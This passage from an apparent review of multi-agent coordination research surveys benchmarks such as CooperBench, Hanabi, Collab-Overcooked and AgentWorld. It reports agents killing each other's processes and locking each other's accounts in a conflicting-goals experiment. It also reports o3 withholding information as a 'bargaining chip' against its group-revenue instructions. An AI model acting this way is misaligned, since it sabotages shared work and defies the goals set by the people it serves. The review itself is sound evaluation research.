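| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

Both GPT models and Sonnet 5 had serious trouble bringing scattered facts together. Opus 5 and Qwen had about the same gap whether or not the facts were scattered, so most of their loss must have come from something else. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day because they wouldn't move a routine appointment.

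The researchers then told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to use facts from another caller, and to finish the booking before the call ended. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the single agent's, but the single agent had not received these instructions. When the researchers replaced the instruction about other callers with a different one, Opus 5 did about as well, but Sonnet 5 reached only 82.9%. This fits the idea that Opus 5 mainly needed a clearer booking policy, while Sonnet 5 also needed help using what other callers had said.

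Agents whose goals exclude each other can't all succeed, even if they understand each other perfectly. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to kill each other's processes and lock each other's accounts. Some groups cleared up this misunderstanding, apologised and called a truce, as Mythos 5 agents did in 98% of runs. But the program could still end up in only one language. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest and the losers gave way, which left two of the three instructions unfulfilled even though the agents understood each other well by then.

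### Structure in place of understanding

If a common ranking or a rule about reading messages can prevent so many failures, developers may be able to design the work so that little can go wrong, even when agents don't understand each other well. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that coordination is a separate layer of a system, which developers can configure without changing the agents or their information. This layer specifies who can message whom, who decides, when agents wait for each other, and how to combine their outputs. Their own test is weak support, since it compared five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 forecasting questions and no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after statistical correction.

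The clinic environment offers better evidence. Opus 5 agents succeeded with 81.0% of patients when they couldn't message each other, compared with 69.5% when they could. Without messages, they could still share information through the calendar and patient notes. In the computing-budget environment, which had no such notes, teams that couldn't message each other achieved only 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. A good shared record can apparently help agents coordinate more than conversation does, at least for some models, though GPT-5.6-terra did slightly worse in the clinic without messages.

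Newer models also coordinate well on code when one agent is in charge. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on 50 web applications. In each team, a lead agent divided the work among up to five others, combined the parts and tested the result.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team | Cost of team relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times |
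| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 times |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, but none is close to CooperBench's loss of 40% or more. The Opus 5.5 lead usually began by writing a contract that set out how the parts would fit together. If the Jinja agents had started from a contract that specified the default value, neither would have had to work out what the other assumed. However, Vals AI did not compare teams with and without a contract, and these models are far stronger than the ones in CooperBench, so the better results can't be attributed to the structure alone.

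A team's structure also has to suit the task. In the game-building experiment, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) used GPT-4.1, an old model, to compare six multi-agent designs with a single agent under the same conditions. At most one design beat the single agent on average over ten benchmarks, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points lower. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which the effect of using a team ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, depending on the task.

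Dividing labour concentrates the need for understanding in the contract that sets out the division. Whoever writes the contract has to know how the parts depend on each other, and everyone else has to interpret it in the same way. The agents that follow it can then succeed while knowing very little about one another, so a well-organised team's success is poor evidence of shared understanding. Some CooperBench pairs made such arrangements themselves. In the successful cases, they named particular files or line ranges, and both partners confirmed the split before starting. After this brief but careful grounding, they could work almost independently.

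Agents won't always have a designer to do this for them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* argues that nobody can fully plan coordination in advance when agents interact freely, and Paliskara and colleagues note that agents serving different people may have no leader. Plans also go out of date. In another CooperBench failure, one agent changed a function to accept several files instead of one, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue from the version it could see. The merged program then passed a list of files to code that expected a single name, and crashed.

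## What coordination benchmarks measure

In CooperBench, one wrong assumption about a partner's code can fail the whole task. Wrong assumptions matter less in other coordination benchmarks, and agents can score well on some of them with little idea of what their partners know. The meaning of a high score depends on what the agents could see, who their partners were, and how much the prompt told them to do.

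### Overcooked and Hanabi

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had agents play four cooperative games, including the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. Two copies of GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, outscored programs trained specifically for the game in three of five kitchens. *CausalPlan* (2025) added a planning method to an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which also beat trained programs in three of five kitchens.

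Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so a cook who sees two onions in the pot can fetch the third without asking. A high score therefore mostly shows that each agent can read the state of the kitchen. Agashe and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about moments in the four games. GPT-4-turbo correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the surroundings, but no model reached 40% on choosing the best next move for the team.

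In the card game Hanabi, each player can see everyone's cards except their own, so players always have different information. Together they build five coloured stacks of cards numbered 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A hint may name only a colour or a number, hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game. GPT-4-turbo pairs averaged 13.3 points, while specially trained programs averaged about 24. The researchers had GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's last move and then double-check its own move. Without those two steps, it scored 4.3.

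Newer models do better at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models. The best, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Models scored higher when the game software listed what each card could still be. When they had to keep track of this themselves, o3 lost about 1.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. A Hanabi score therefore partly reflects how well a model keeps track of the cards, which it could do badly even if it understood its partner's hints.

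### Habits that a new partner would not share

Agents can get a near-perfect Hanabi score by using a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player that hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left. This works well between players that trained together, but a new partner would think the hint was about blue cards.

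Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, while cross-play pairs agents developed separately. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows how results can differ between the two. It reports training players 30 separate times on a tiny version of Hanabi, in which one player uses one of two signals to show which hand it has. Either signal can stand for either hand. Different runs settled on different codes, and players from runs with different codes failed to coordinate when paired.

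One remedy is to make arbitrary codes useless during training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a method that does this in Hanabi by shuffling, at the start of each game, the colours one player sees. "Blue" can't come to mean "play the first card" if the partner may see red. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that players trained this way tend to hint a card's number to show that it is safe to play. This is still a convention, so the method leaves fewer possible codes, but players still need to share one.

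Agashe and colleagues also paired Hanabi agents with unfamiliar partners. A trained program that scored 23.7 with a copy of itself scored only 11.3 and 8.0 with two new partners. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two partners. This is encouraging, but each figure comes from only three games. The new partners had also been trained to give hints that don't rely on a private code, so they were about as easy to understand as an unfamiliar partner could be. Ramesh and colleagues found something similar when they added one Grok-3-mini to teams of o4-mini. The mixed teams' scores fell between those of teams made up entirely of one model or the other. Language models may cope better with unfamiliar partners because they were trained on the same human advice about Hanabi.

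Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game that offers no such advice. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Either player can also opt out for a point or less. Nothing in the rules links the light to an animal. If Bob guesses, and p is the chance that he reads the light as Alice intends, then:

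expected score from the light = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so Alice should use the light only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, p is about 0.5, so the expected score from using the light is about zero.

Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for the cat, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but concluded that "on" would usually mean the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant the dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5 points.

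Even identical copies of a model don't always share a code. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from 75%. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Stronger models don't reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

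Alice and Bob can't talk before the game, whereas most of the agents in earlier experiments could have written "on means cat". The game therefore tests whether an agent notices that common ground is missing, not whether it can build any. Noticing still matters when agents can talk, because an agent that thinks its own interpretation is the natural one has no reason to ask about its partner's.

Agents may also score better in cross-play because they need less common ground. When Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, the agents consistently removed the wall. In other games, the same instruction made agents keep choosing the safe option, even though they could have worked out a convention with their partners as they played.

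### Separate kitchens

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the kitchen game so that the cooks have to communicate. Each cook has different equipment, they can pass things only across a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many joint actions they need. GPT-4o pairs completed 94% of attempts at the easiest level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the hardest. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores don't show how well current models would do.

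The benchmark also scores the process. The researchers wrote out the action sequences that would complete each task. A request counts as correct if it would move the partner further along one of these sequences, and a response counts as correct if it advances one of them. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at making requests.

Responding is easy partly because the prompt fixes the form of a request. A cook who wants an apple must send the exact command "request(pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser))", and the partner only has to carry it out. Unlike "the old addresses", this command is unambiguous. Making a request is harder because the cook must work out which step comes next. Models usually got the first joint action right and later ones wrong, but they did much better on a later action when the researchers moved it to the start of the recipe. This suggests that many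 failures come from losing track of a long task rather than from misunderstanding the partner.

### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who holds what, and agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks without limit. Their instructions are to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always requests, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which serves as the ceiling.

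The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why groups fell short. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

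When the software answered every request, o3 did nearly as well as the simple program, so it could ask for pieces and finish tasks. Its groups did badly because the agents didn't send each other what they needed. In 39.3% of its private thoughts, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it to bargain, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for sending pieces, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, nearly tripled its output. Its low score is therefore poor evidence of misunderstanding, since an agent has to know what its partner wants in order to bargain.

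The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. In the ordinary game, its truthful replies equalled 94.6% of the requests it received, yet its score fell by two-thirds when the software made all the requests. Perfect requests should have helped a model that was so willing to reply. However, the software asked every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with the number of requests. Yadav and colleagues interpret the low scores in that column as withholding, but the scores probably also depend on how well a model handles many requests at once.

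A high score shows that agents ask, share and finish promptly. It reveals little about whether they can work out what others know, because they can read that in the public list. Explicitly instructing GPT-5 mini to request, send and submit doubled its output, but a score under that prompt mainly measures how well the model follows a procedure.

### AgentWorld and useful effort

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. The 100 main tasks range from making a magic staff to surveying a continent. Agents have different skills and starting places, take one action per round, and can coordinate only by chat. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52.0% of the tasks, compared with 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini and 20% for DeepSeek R1-70B. These are smaller or older models, so 52.0% is not the limit for current agents.

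A team can succeed while most of its members do nothing useful. The researchers therefore added a measure called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, which is the share of all actions, including messages, that helped to bring about the result. They calculate it from a graph of which actions made others possible:

1. A model judge, GPT-4.1, identifies the action or actions that directly completed the task.
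2. Starting with the last round, the judge picks out any action that enabled one already identified, and adds it to the set.
3. It repeats this for each earlier round, back to the first.
4. The score is the number of actions in the set divided by the number of all actions. A failed task scores zero.

Suppose three agents have to make a staff. In this simplified version, one log makes enough sticks. Bold marks the actions that lead to the staff.

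| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Cuts a log** | Asks for a log | Explores |
| 2 | **Gives the log to the woodworker** | Waits | Explores |
| 3 | Cuts another log | **Makes sticks** | Asks for sticks |
| 4 | Cuts another log | **Gives the sticks to the wizard** | Waits |
| 5 | Rests | Waits | **Makes the staff** |

The judge traces the staff back through the gift of sticks, the making of the sticks and the gift of the log to the cutting of the first log. Five of the 15 actions contributed, so the score is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. If the judge also counts the two requests as helpful, the score rises to 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47. The judge's instructions are to include anything even somewhat helpful, so the measure is closer to an upper limit. In a real run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions counted, or 44.4%. A person who checked 84 of the judge's decisions agreed with 82%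 of them (kappa = 0.64).

In the tasks it completed, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.609, so about three-fifths of its actions were useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in the tasks it completed, at 0.653. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of Gemini 3 Flash's actions contributed to success, but they base this on its average of 0.320 across all tasks, which counts every failed task as zero.

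Even a score of 1 wouldn't show mutual belief. If the lumberjack in the example thought the woodworker wanted firewood, the log would still arrive, the woodworker would still make sticks, and the graph would be the same. The agents also start with relevant recipes and their teammates' usernames, such as "t01_woodworker_agent", so they can often guess who needs what without establishing anything together. Errors in the messages are more informative. The researchers found 61 in Gemini's chats, and the largest group (37.7%) involved out-of-date or redundant messages, such as asking about sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

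Gemini teams did better when they could communicate, completing 52.0% of all 100 tasks with chat and 22.9% without it. A single agent with every role and item completed 28.6%, but it may not be a clean full-information baseline, because it would have had far fewer actions than a team if it had the same number of rounds. The two lower percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, which suggests that those runs used a subset of the tasks, so the comparison with 52.0% may be slightly off.

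### Six questions to ask of a score

The table compares these benchmarks with the main experiments from earlier sections. "Partners varied" means agents also worked with partners other than copies of themselves.

| Benchmark or experiment | Private information necessary? | Full-information baseline? | Shared history removed? | Partners varied? | Process measured? | Behaviour dictated by prompt? |
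|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference games | Yes | No | In some | In some | Yes | In some |
| Collaboration gap studies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In one test |
| MT-PingEval | Yes | Not in main test | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Negotiation game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In side tests |
| PARLEY | In most puzzles | No | No | No | Yes | In second set of runs |
| CooperBench | Not always | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
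| Overcooked (LLM-Coordination) | No | No | No | Yes | Separate questions | No |
| Hanabi (LLM-Coordination) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Separate questions | Partly |
| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AgentWorld | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zero-cost cooperation | Yes | Perfect-play program | No | No | Yes | In one test |
| Cat-and-dog game | Yes | No | Partners have none | Yes | Reasoning only | In one test |

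Most of the benchmarks measure the process in some way, but few remove shared history. Collab-Overcooked and AgentWorld measure the process in detail, but every team in their main tests consists of copies of one model, so shared training could account for some of the teams' success.

The negotiation game has the best set of controls. Yao and colleagues also show that a pair has to exchange at least three messages to work out the best joint plan, so a pair can't reliably find it with one long opening message. But a pair could still find it by luck, and Yao and colleagues did not ask the agents privately what they thought they had agreed.

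### Is the conversation part of the result?

Many evaluations check whether the agents finished the task and treat their messages as a means to that end. İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, argue that this misunderstands what the messages do. They think agents working together form the plan in the conversation itself, because a request in ordinary language is rarely precise enough to settle everything before work begins. They reject the view that an agent makes a plan internally and then uses language to give instructions or report results.

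İnan and colleagues give an example in which one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed", but the two are assuming different time zones. Both may have used the calendar software correctly, but neither first checked what "2 PM" meant. İnan and colleagues therefore want agents to treat a clarifying question as a step in the plan, just like the calendar entry, and to weigh asking against acting. They also want agents to keep a record of what both sides have accepted, separate from their private notes. Evaluators would then measure whether agents raise an ambiguity before they act on it.

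The paper argues against making agents spell everything out in advance, because vague language saves effort when partners can easily correct each other. It reports no experiment, however, and much of its evidence about models is old.

The case against measuring process is that users need only results. Somebody who wants a meeting scheduled at the right time has no reason to care whether the agents asked each other good questions, and may not want to pay for the extra messages. Measures of process can also reward the wrong behaviour. In AgentWorld, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third out of four, and in CooperBench the pairs that asked more questions had more merge conflicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found that competence at separate skills doesn't reliably lead to success on a complete task.

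The case for judging systems by their results is convincing when someone is choosing between two systems for a fixed job, provided that the test resembles the job. It is weaker when conditions will change. If both agents assume London time in every test, "2 PM" will always work, and a perfect record doesn't show what will happen when a partner in New York joins. A user may also discover a bad result too late, such as after an agent has deleted the addresses.

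Better outcome tests can partly answer this objection. An evaluator could put the agents in different time zones in half of the runs and check when the meeting takes place. Pairs that never ask about time zones would then fail, without anyone having to code their messages. The evaluator would still need the transcripts to explain the failures, because a wrong time could come from an unasked question, a broken promise or a bug in the calendar software, and each needs a different fix.
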